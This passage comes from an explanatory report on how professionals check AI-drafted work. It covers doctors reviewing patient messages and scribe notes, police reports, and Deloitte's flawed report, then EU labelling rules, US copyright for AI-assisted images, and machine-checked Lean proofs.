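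Comparing case counts could be misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs that AI has polished and 1,000 that AI has drafted, and false citations remain in 1% of the polished briefs and 5% of the drafted ones. That leaves 100 faulty polished briefs and 50 faulty drafted ones. If readers catch 10% of the faulty polished briefs and 80% of the faulty drafted ones, the database will contain 10 polished briefs and 40 drafted ones. Someone counting cases would conclude that drafting causes four times as many faulty filings as polishing. It actually causes half as many, although each drafted brief is five times as likely to be faulty.

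Charlotin's table has columns for the AI tool, the kind of fabrication, the outcome and the fine, but none for how much of the filing the AI wrote, so even the naive count would require further work.

Error rates have to come from testing. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures describe the tools' output before any lawyer had checked it, and the tools have changed since. Researchers could find out how many errors reach the courts by drawing filings at random, verifying every citation, and asking the lawyers in confidence how they had used AI. They would also need to check citations in filings from before 2022, because lawyers were misquoting cases long before chatbots.

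## Clinicians, police officers and consultants who sign AI drafts

An opposing lawyer has a reason to look for false citations in a brief, but most professional documents have no such reader. Few patients know enough to dispute a message from their doctor, and another doctor may not open the notes of a visit until years later. AI now often writes the whole first draft of these messages and notes, so catching errors depends heavily on the professional who reviews them.

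### Patient messages with planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to messages from patients. The patients' messages came through portals, which are secure websites linked to medical records. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary-care doctors in the simulation each reviewed 18 drafts and edited them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

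In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four flawed AI drafts. They missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one doctor fixed all four. For each draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, and seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent the draft unchanged. At least four others therefore edited each draft but left the error in, so an edit is poor evidence that someone checked the draft.

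Only five doctors noticed that the draft had missed the ketoacidosis. Its generic advice on stomach viruses would have suited a child who had one, so reading the draft closely would not have exposed the problem on its own. A doctor had to read the parent's message and reach her own diagnosis. The lawyer faces the same difficulty when a fully generated brief omits a precedent.

The study was small, used one hospital system, and put no real patients at risk. It had no group of doctors writing their own replies, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. The researchers suspect automation complacency, since most of the drafts were fine and 90% of the doctors said they trusted them.

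Clinicians appear to be choosier in real use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that their overall use of AI drafts was 19.4%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts they used. A Dartmouth team analysed more than 146,000 portal conversations and found that drafts often lacked clinical context. One of the researchers, Sarah Preum, said AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one", according to Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). These findings don't show how many errors remained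 in the drafts clinicians sent.

### AI scribes and the notes doctors sign

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note for the patient's record. The doctor then edits and signs it. Unlike a lawyer reading a generated brief, she can compare the draft with her own memory of the conversation.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. They rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5.

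| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts | Share with a serious rating (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented something nobody had discussed | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Misattributed or wrongly included something from the visit | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Showed possible bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problem, and 5.3% had at least one serious one. The serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes, a wrong dose in the treatment plan, and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. The true rates could be higher, because the doctors could report only what they noticed. They had volunteered for the pilot and assessed their own patients' notes, usually on the same day.

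The scribe's vendor separately measured how much doctors edited the AI's drafts. They changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 14.9% of notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A low figure might mean a good draft or a careless reader. A high figure doesn't prove careful reading either, because a doctor who dislikes the scribe's style may rewrite half the note and still miss a wrong dose that would take one word to correct. Taylor and colleagues plan to compare the vendor's figures with doctors' ratings, which would at least show whether faulty drafts get more editing.

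In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised how the province had chosen its approved AI scribes. Evaluators had noticed inaccurate notes from most of the approved vendors. Most of the systems recorded a different drug from the one prescribed in the test conversations, according to CP24 (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research group, reports that all 20 vendors' systems had at least one problem, 45% invented something, and 30% produced incomplete notes. These are percentages of vendors, so they don't show how often a given scribe makes a mistake.

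One critic, quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the audit described tools from 2024 and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". The first objection is fair, since scribes have probably improved. But assuming that clinicians will review drafts doesn't establish how many errors they will catch, and the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation were reviewing drafts too.

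AI scribes also wrote worse notes than clinicians in a study by researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration. The researchers gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and raters scored the notes without knowing which were written by AI. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher for every visit. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult, with accented speech, background noise or masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The raters scored the AI's drafts before any clinician had corrected them, so the gap shows how much work the reviewer has to do, not how bad the signed note would be.

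Dutch-speaking cardiologists describe in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) how an AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), an error that is easy to catch. They also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note, after a patient had talked about their cancer history. A tired reader could miss that error more easily because the line is plausible in a medical record. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), 47% of surveyed staff reported invented content, and one doctor complained that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". If that doctor had signed the note unread, later readers would have taken those conclusions to be the doctor's.

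### Radiologists who disagree with the AI

The cardiologists write that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed", but a jury might not blame her equally in every case. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied this question for radiologists, whose AI tools usually flag possible abnormalities in a scan instead of drafting a document.

In their first experiment, more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives results for a case in which a radiologist missed a bleed in a stroke patient's brain:

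| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, so participants evidently treated the AI's answer as a standard for what a competent person should have seen. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, which would explain why learning its error rate made participants more lenient.

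All 282 participants in the second experiment read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist had reported none. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag. In the other, he read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after the single read, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double read. The latter rate is close to the one from the first experiment for a radiologist who had no AI.

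Reading the scan first lets the radiologist reach a conclusion before the AI can influence it. If she records that conclusion before seeing the AI's, anyone can later see whether she changed her mind. A hospital could then count how often the AI corrected a mistake and how often it led her to abandon a right answer. The AI can still analyse the entire scan. The first reading gives her something of her own to compare with the AI's version, as an earlier draft does for a lawyer.

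The same order might suit drafted documents. A doctor could write "possible ketoacidosis, needs emergency care now" before opening the AI's reply, and a draft about stomach viruses would then immediately look wrong to her. This would take extra time, and it would work only if the software hid the draft until she had written something. It might not keep her judgment independent for long, since people in the experiment with sad and happy faces also answered first and still gradually took on the AI's bias.

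Bernstein's experiments measured blame, not accuracy. The imaginary patient was harmed in both versions of the second experiment, and missing a bleed on two reads is arguably no better than missing it on one. Real juries also hear witnesses and deliberate, unlike the participants. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double read would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too.

These jurors still create a worrying incentive. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, argues that radiologists have reason not to contradict an AI because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports his view that this leads to needless tests and anxiety for patients. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice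 Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, cite similar American evidence that lay jurors are harder on doctors who reject an AI's recommendation. They note that court-appointed experts decide liability in some countries, so the incentive may differ there.

Radiologists seem to defer more to an AI as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, become complacent, or grown wary of being the one who overruled it. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate did not change. That is mildly reassuring, though most unnecessary treatment would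 not show up in the death rate.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

A police report can determine whether prosecutors charge someone, and an officer may rely on it in court months later to remember what happened. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a product called Draft One that writes the report's narrative. The officer uploads the camera's audio, software transcribes it, and a language model writes a narrative from the transcript. The officer then edits and approves the narrative before exporting it to the department's records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in its guide to requesting these records that Draft One uses ChatGPT.

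An AI draft of a police report can contain only what the microphone recorded and what the model inferred from it. If a suspect silently reached for his pocket, the officer has to add that herself. The finished report may therefore mix the officer's observations with the model's interpretation of the audio, and a defence lawyer would want to know which is which.

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on police reports, emails, department policies and Axon's manuals. EFF concluded that it is often impossible to tell which parts of a report AI wrote. Draft One did not keep the original draft once the officer had finished. If an officer generated several drafts from the same audio, nobody could later check whether they described events differently. Axon had promoted its audit log as the main safeguard, but EFF obtained examples and found little in them about how officers used the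 tool. Some departments could not list their AI-assisted reports. A police captain in Lafayette, Indiana, told a Politico reporter in 2024 that his department had no way to search for them, and the department gave EFF the same answer six months later.

In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon defended not keeping the AI's drafts. It said that officers remain fully responsible, that a person must edit, review and approve every report, and that police have long saved only the final version. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because an officer who discards her own rough draft still wrote every word of the final report, but if she discards the AI's draft, she destroys the only direct evidence of which words she didn't write.

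Suppose a police report says that a driver "admitted" drinking, but the recording is ambiguous. In court, the officer could say that the AI wrote the word and she overlooked it. If the AI's draft wasn't saved, nobody could confirm or refute this. She would still have signed the report, but the court would not know whether she had misheard the driver or overlooked the AI's wording. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, avoids this problem by refusing all narratives written with AI help, according to EFF, though the office's memo leaves open accepting them once the products improve.

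California's Senate Bill 524 became law on 10 October 2025, according to GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every police agency in the state to have a policy on reports written fully or partly by AI, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*. Each such report must name the AI program and state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true. This is stricter than a lawyer's certification, which covers only what the lawyer believes after a reasonable inquiry.

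The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage used to create the report. The law defines a first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, so presumably a lawyer can't treat the AI's wording as something the officer once said and then changed.

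Like the Linux kernel's tag, the disclosure sentence doesn't show how much the AI wrote. The saved draft is much more useful. EFF, which supported the bill, explains that judges, defence lawyers and auditors can compare it with the final report to see who wrote what.

That comparison can miss text the AI wrote, however, because the law requires the agency to keep only the first draft. If an officer generates a second draft, changes one sentence and signs, everything new in the second draft will look like the officer's work. The law also defines AI narrowly, covering tools that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it may not apply to an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot. When a sentence is the same in the draft and the report, the comparison shows that the AI wrote it, but not whether the officer remembered the event that way or overlooked the sentence.

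### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A client can ask for a refund on a consultant's report, but the report isn't tested in court or on a patient. In late 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about 440,000 Australian dollars, to review a welfare compliance system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in mid-2025.

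Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book that did not exist. He found around twenty errors, including references to invented academic work and a made-up quotation from a judgment in the "robodebt" case, which concerned an earlier automated welfare scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from recipients.

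Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, and the department posted a corrected version in October. That version disclosed for the first time that part of the work had used a GPT-4o-based tool that the department had licensed and hosted. According to the disclosure, the tool was used for technical work on traceability and documentation. The disclosure did not say that the model had written the references, and Deloitte did not publicly blame AI for the errors. The public evidence doesn't establish how much of the report AI wrote, although the report is often described as written by AI.

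Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, but an Australian senator, Barbara Pocock, argued that it should return all of the money. The firm and the department both said the corrections did not change the findings or recommendations. Rudge was not convinced, because the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had never been based on specific evidence. If he was right, the problem was more serious than false references, because somebody had written the conclusion first and found support for it afterwards.

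### Separating the AI's words from the signer's

In each of these professions someone clearly answers for the signed document. It is much harder to find out later which words the AI supplied:

| Document | What survives besides the final text | Whether it separates the AI's words |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note in the Davis pilot | The vendor's count of changed words, available by note for 960 of 7,545 | No, it gives only an amount |
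| Scan read before and after the AI's result | Both of the radiologist's conclusions, if the hospital records them | Yes, for the diagnosis |
| Police report from Draft One, as EFF found it in 2025 | The camera recording and a log of limited use | Usually not |
| Police report under SB 524 | The first AI draft and the identity of any footage used | Mostly, unless the officer generated more than one draft |
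| Deloitte's report | Two published versions and a general disclosure | No, both versions are Deloitte's |

Hospitals could probably catch up with California at little expense. A vendor that counts the words a doctor changed must have had both the draft and the signed note, so a hospital could ask it to keep them. Recordings of visits raise harder privacy questions, but with patients' consent researchers could keep a sample and compare the recordings, drafts and signed notes. That would show how many of a scribe's errors doctors correct, how many they leave in the signed note, and how many new ones they add.

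## Legal lines between assisted and generated work

California requires the same disclosure on a police report whether AI wrote one paragraph or the whole narrative. Other rules treat assisted and generated work differently, which requires a way to distinguish them. EU regulators tried to define the two as separate categories but abandoned the attempt within three months. Their rules now depend mainly on whether AI changed the meaning of a work and, for some texts, on whether a person reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. The US Copyright Office looks for a person's creative choices, and in 2025 it found enough of them in a picture made entirely of AI output.

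### What toolmakers must mark in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides most of its duties between providers, which put AI systems on the market under their own name, and deployers, which use those systems for purposes other than personal, non-professional ones. A company that releases an image generator is a provider, and a newspaper that uses the generator to illustrate an article is a deployer.

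EU law requires providers of AI systems to mark AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to detect the mark. The legal text, reproduced by Search Engine Journal, exempts tools that perform an "assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

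A provider can't skip the mark because a person made most of the work, since the duty covers mixed content too. What matters is whether the AI materially changed the work's meaning, style or intent. The Commission gives examples on both sides:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar, minor polishing of style | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
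| Removing dust spots or red-eye | Removing a person or object in a way that changes the picture's meaning |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Filling in pixels to fit a new picture shape | Altering someone's body shape |

Some works are still hard to classify. If a model rewrites every sentence of a news article but keeps every fact, it changes the article's style but perhaps not its meaning. Under the Commission's definition of standard editing, a material change of style is enough to require a mark, but the Commission's example of rewriting mentions style, structure and meaning together.

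The last row of the table raises a different problem because a provider can't know in advance whether an edit will be exempt. When Channel Nine broadcast the altered photograph of Georgie Purcell, it said its staff had only been resizing the picture. Filling in pixels for a new shape is exempt but changing a body is not, so whether the same click is exempt depends on what the software draws. A provider also can't tell whether a grammar correction has reversed a student's reason, as one of Claude Haiku's did, without comparing the two versions. A provider's safest course is to mark everything its model returns, but then the mark will also appear on work in which the model only corrected commas.

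Repeated edits also create a gap. The exemption depends on how the output differs from the input the user supplied, and on the tenth edit that input is usually the result of the ninth. Ten minor alterations could therefore add up to a substantial one that no provider had to mark. The Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment, so an authority might look at the whole chain, but a provider whose tool made only one of the edits could not.

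A mark also gives little information about who is responsible for the content. It has to show that AI generated or manipulated the content, but providers don't have to record which part or keep a history of changes. The European Commission says that, for privacy reasons, marking should not involve information about the content's creator. Someone who finds the mark therefore has to look elsewhere to learn what the AI did and who approved it.

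### Source code and short outputs

The Commission exempts source code from the marking duty, including the comments programmers write for one another. It reasons that the duty exists to protect people from deception, and code is meant for computers to run. That may be right about deception, but the exemption doesn't help a maintainer who has to decide whether to trust a function. Software therefore depends on voluntary records, such as the commit tag that the Linux kernel's developers tried and dropped.

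Short outputs, including single words, image captions and button labels, are also exempt from marking. Marking a single word would be impractical because it has almost no room for a watermark. But autocomplete also works in short pieces, so an article built up from its suggestions might never need a mark. A caption can also mislead on its own, for example if AI writes the wrong name under a genuine photograph of a suspect.

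### Deepfakes and reviewed articles

Deployers have separate duties to readers and viewers, who must be able to see or hear the label without special software. The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include an invented person who could plausibly exist. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a less intrusive label.

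The share of a picture that AI produced doesn't determine whether it is a deepfake. A real car shown against a generated background usually isn't one, but a generated image that makes a product look better than it is would be. Removing a passer-by from the background may be too minor to count, but the Commission warns that substantial background edits to news photographs can mislead.

The deployer's intentions don't matter either. A European broadcaster in Channel Nine's position would have to label the picture even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone, and blaming the software wouldn't remove that duty. This makes clear who is responsible for an edit, but it works less well when the deployer hasn't noticed the change. The Westbrook police believed that ChatGPT had added only a badge to their photograph, and a department that believes this has no reason to think the photograph needs a label.

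Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission requires that review to be done by someone with relevant knowledge, who must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, a quick approval and a review by another AI system don't count. Amir Mostafavi looked at the format of his AI-enhanced brief and ran it through other AI tools, which would not have met this standard if he had been publishing news. Any substantive AI change after the review cancels the exemption, so an editor who approves an article and then has a model tighten it must review it again or label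 it.

Under these rules, a newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written article about a council decision without a visible label if an editor has checked it properly and the publisher takes responsibility. Readers might expect a stricter rule for that article than for one a reporter wrote herself, but the newspaper must disclose the use of AI in the reporter's article if AI rewrote one paragraph and nobody reviewed it. The AI provider has a separate duty to mark the generated text, which still applies in the first case, though the mark may be lost when the text is copied to the newspaper's website.

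All of these duties are now in force. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Deployers have had to label since August, regardless of how old their tools are. They needn't label pictures made before then, but for text the relevant date is when it was published, not when it was made. The law firm Reed Smith lists a further deadline of 2 February 2027 for providers to make watermark detection work across different systems. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

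### The two categories that the EU dropped

The Commission also had independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply. The first draft, from December 2025, sorted content into two categories. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked update*, "fully AI-generated" meant that a system had made the content autonomously, with no authentic human-authored material. "AI-assisted" covered any mixture of human and AI material, such as a photo with an object removed or a beauty filter applied. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) also lists replacing a face or voice as AI-assisted.

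Other features of the draft would have helped a checker more than the categories did. CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content* describes plans for an interactive icon that could show which elements AI had generated or altered. Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* (2025) reports that publishers claiming the exemption for reviewed text would have had to document who held editorial responsibility, how they had reviewed the text, which version they approved, and when.

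In March 2026, the second draft removed the two categories. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) explains the revision in general terms, as a way to simplify the code and give companies more flexibility. AI Central, in *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, suspects that the drafters tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the rules. The newsletter points out that a photographer who removes a power line and a propagandist who fabricates a picture of a politician both use generative AI.

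That pair of examples is a hard test for any rule, but the first draft's categories had a more basic fault. Even a perfectly clear boundary between them would have done little to help viewers decide whether to believe a picture. A removed power line and a swapped face both counted as "AI-assisted", although the swapped face is far more likely to deceive someone. A generated picture of a plausible but unremarkable meadow would have gone in the supposedly more artificial category.

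The final code came out on 10 June 2026, and in July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, judged it adequate. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories agree to use visible icons or labels and to have suitable policies for human review or editorial control. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. The code leaves the question of how much AI is too much to the Commission's guidelines, which use the tests of meaning and review described above.

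AI Central complained in March that deployers had no criteria for deciding when a label was necessary. The long lists of examples in the July guidelines partly fill this gap. Harder cases still need individual judgement, and companies that would rather not add a label will be the first to make it.

### Human authorship and AI material

Copyright depends on what a person created, so the law has to separate human contributions from AI ones within the same work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that existing law can handle this. Using AI to assist human creativity does not affect protection, and a person's own expression stays protected when the work also includes AI material. Copyright does not protect purely AI-generated material or material over which a person had too little control.

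The Copyright Office thinks prompts alone don't give users enough control with current technology. Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* lists the Office's reasons: a system may add things the user didn't ask for, leave out things she did ask for, and return a different result each time for the same prompt.

A person can own her selection and arrangement of material she doesn't own, as an anthology's editor can own the choice and order of its poems. The U.S. Copyright Office applied this principle in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with human-written text and images generated by Midjourney. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the book was protected but the individual images were not. Likewise, if a lawyer wrote a treatise herself except for one paragraph written by her AI system, the treatise as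 a whole would keep its protection.

The Office's report also says that tools for regenerating one region of an image, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control where individual elements go (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”*, 2025). Whether that control amounts to authorship depends on the case.

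### "A Single Piece of American Cheese"

Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, applied in 2024 to register the copyright in a picture of a woman with a fractured, glassy face and spaghetti for hair.

 The Office refused the application in August 2024 and reversed itself on 30 January 2025, the same month that it published the report.

*Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) describes how Keirsey made the picture. Keirsey generated three images from a text prompt, chose one, and placed it on a larger digital canvas. He then used inpainting more than 35 times in ten minutes to refine the image and add new elements, including a third eye, an upper body and the melting cheese. Each edit took about 17 seconds on average, including generation time.

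Invoke (2025) says the image consists entirely of AI-generated material. Invoke, which is legally the author as Keirsey's employer, claimed rights only in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted pieces. In a letter quoted in Mondaq's *A Landmark Ruling*, the Copyright Office found "a sufficient amount of human original authorship" in those choices.

Better evidence seems to have changed the Office's mind, since the picture was the same both times. Invoke sent a timelapse video and an explanation of Keirsey's part in the work. Its software had also stored every accepted edit as a separate layer, a much fuller record than most people keep. Patry thought the changes were slight and doubted that many artists would have comparable tools and legal help. Invoke also had a commercial interest in the result, and *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*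 (2025) calls the registration as much an advertisement as a legal development. The company openly said it wanted to find the "floor" for protection.

Keirsey's edits were bounded, but they weren't partial generation, because the rest of the picture was AI output as well. Someone who starts with her own photograph can end up in nearly the same place. If each edit replaces a share *a* of the picture, at a random position, the share of the original left after *n* edits is on average

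$$(1 - a)^n$$

If each mask covers a randomly placed 4% of the picture, about the median size in the Inpainting Exchange tests, just under half of the photograph is left after 17 edits, and 24% after 35. Real edits aren't random, and a photographer who keeps correcting the same spot will preserve more. But no single edit looks like the one that made her picture mostly generated. She could still have rights in what is left of the photograph and perhaps in the arrangement of the new parts, and her name could still be on the registration.

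That credit doesn't mean she checked anything, because the Office looks for creative choices, and a person can make those in a picture that misrepresents what happened.

### Court rulings since the registration

None of the court decisions mentioned in these accounts tested the Cheese registration. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), this settles that AI can't be the author, but not how much a person must contribute when using it.

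*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in a federal court in Colorado, concerns that second point. Jason Allen made an image with Midjourney, using more than 600 prompts by his count, then revised it in Photoshop. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says he could probably have registered the image if he had disclaimed the part that Midjourney made. He refused and claimed the whole image. The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, and McBrayer, a law firm that tracks it, expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year.

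The US Copyright Office refused to register Allen's image, made with 600 prompts, but registered Keirsey's, made with 35 edits. The two decisions show that the Office considers whether a person controlled particular elements, not how much effort they put in. ChatGPT Is Eating the World objects that this is a false distinction, because inpainting, the method Keirsey used, also relies on prompts. The objection has some merit, but an inpainting mask lets the user decide where a change goes, which a prompt for a whole image often doesn't.

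Applicants must disclaim AI material if the work contains more than a *de minimis* (trivial) amount of it. The Office says it has registered thousands of works made using AI, and it relies largely on what applicants tell it. Like the kernel's tag, the disclaimer therefore depends on people being honest about their use of AI. It also won't usually show which parts a person made, because a brief, high-level statement is enough.

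### Meta's labels for edited photographs

In May 2024 Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts when it found standard signals of AI use in an image file. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. The signals showed that someone had used an AI tool, but the label described the whole picture as made with AI. In July Meta acknowledged that retouching tools had been triggering the label and changed it to "AI info".

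In September 2024, Meta moved its AI label into a post's menu if AI had only edited the content, but kept the label visible on content its systems identified as generated. The EU's drafters later tried and abandoned roughly the same division. Both versions have the same weakness, since a misleading edit to a real photograph gets the less visible label. Meta had separately reserved the right to add a more prominent label where the risk of deceiving the public was high.

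EU law now requires the deployer, meaning whoever used the AI to make a deepfake, to label it. A platform that distributes other people's posts isn't a deployer, and Reed Smith notes that it does not become one by displaying a label. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks that AI providers add, and the EU's law on online services lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

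### Amount, meaning or a responsible person

| Rule | Amount generated | Effect on meaning | Responsible human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | Only to exclude very short outputs | Main test | Not considered |
| EU deepfake label | Not decisive | Main test, judged by whether it would mislead | Doesn't remove the duty |
| EU label for public-interest text | Not decisive | Matters if AI changes the text after review | Main test |
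| US copyright | Decides whether a disclaimer is necessary | Not considered | Requires a human author, not a checker |
| Meta's label from September 2024 | Separates edited from generated content | Separate label for high-risk deception | Not considered |

Amount is the least useful of the three for accountability, although it sounds objective. A deleted "not" can do more harm than a page of faithful paraphrase, and many small edits can add up to a large change without any of them exceeding a per-edit limit. Amount is still a reasonable guide to how much work a reviewer faces.

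For pictures, an edit's effect on meaning is a better test. A photographer can then remove dust without a warning label, while a small edit that changes the evidence would still need one. But somebody has to notice the effect and judge it honestly, which is difficult without the original.

The responsible-human test is the best of these rules for published text, because it requires a competent check and gives readers someone to hold to account. But the check can still fail. The doctors who missed two-thirds of the flawed patient messages were qualified and were reviewing the substance, so most would probably have met a similar standard. The publicly named party can also be a company or a job title, so a complaint may never reach the person who read the text.

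The record required by the EU's first draft would help with both problems because it would show who reviewed which version and when. Publishers could also save the AI's first draft, as California police must.

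## Whole generation checked by tests and formal proofs

The lawyers, doctors and editors in the earlier cases had to check what the AI wrote by reading it, so a longer draft meant more work. In some fields, a program can do nearly all of the checking. This leads to the most serious objection to limiting AI to partial edits, which is that the AI's part can be any size as long as the part a person has to check is small.

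The objection rests on the difference between partial generation, which limits the AI's output, and a bounded check, which limits how much a person has to examine, however much the AI wrote. In Lijo's model, checking time depends on how long an error takes to find, and that need not grow with the length of the work if a machine does the searching.

### How a proof checker works

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument down to the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. People used to write these proofs by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. This year, AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

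Both the statement of a theorem and its proof are code in Lean, the system that mathematicians use most. Here is a small example:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := hm.add hn
```

Everything before ":=" is the statement, which is that the sum of two even natural numbers is even. The rest is the proof, which cites a fact from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. A reader has to understand the statement and know how the author defined "Even". If the definition covered every number, the theorem would be true but useless.

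She doesn't have to read the proof, because a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. People often use other programs to search for proofs, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody needs to trust those programs, because they must produce a complete proof for the kernel to check. The same applies to an AI model, however many wrong proofs it produces before finding one that works.

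### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

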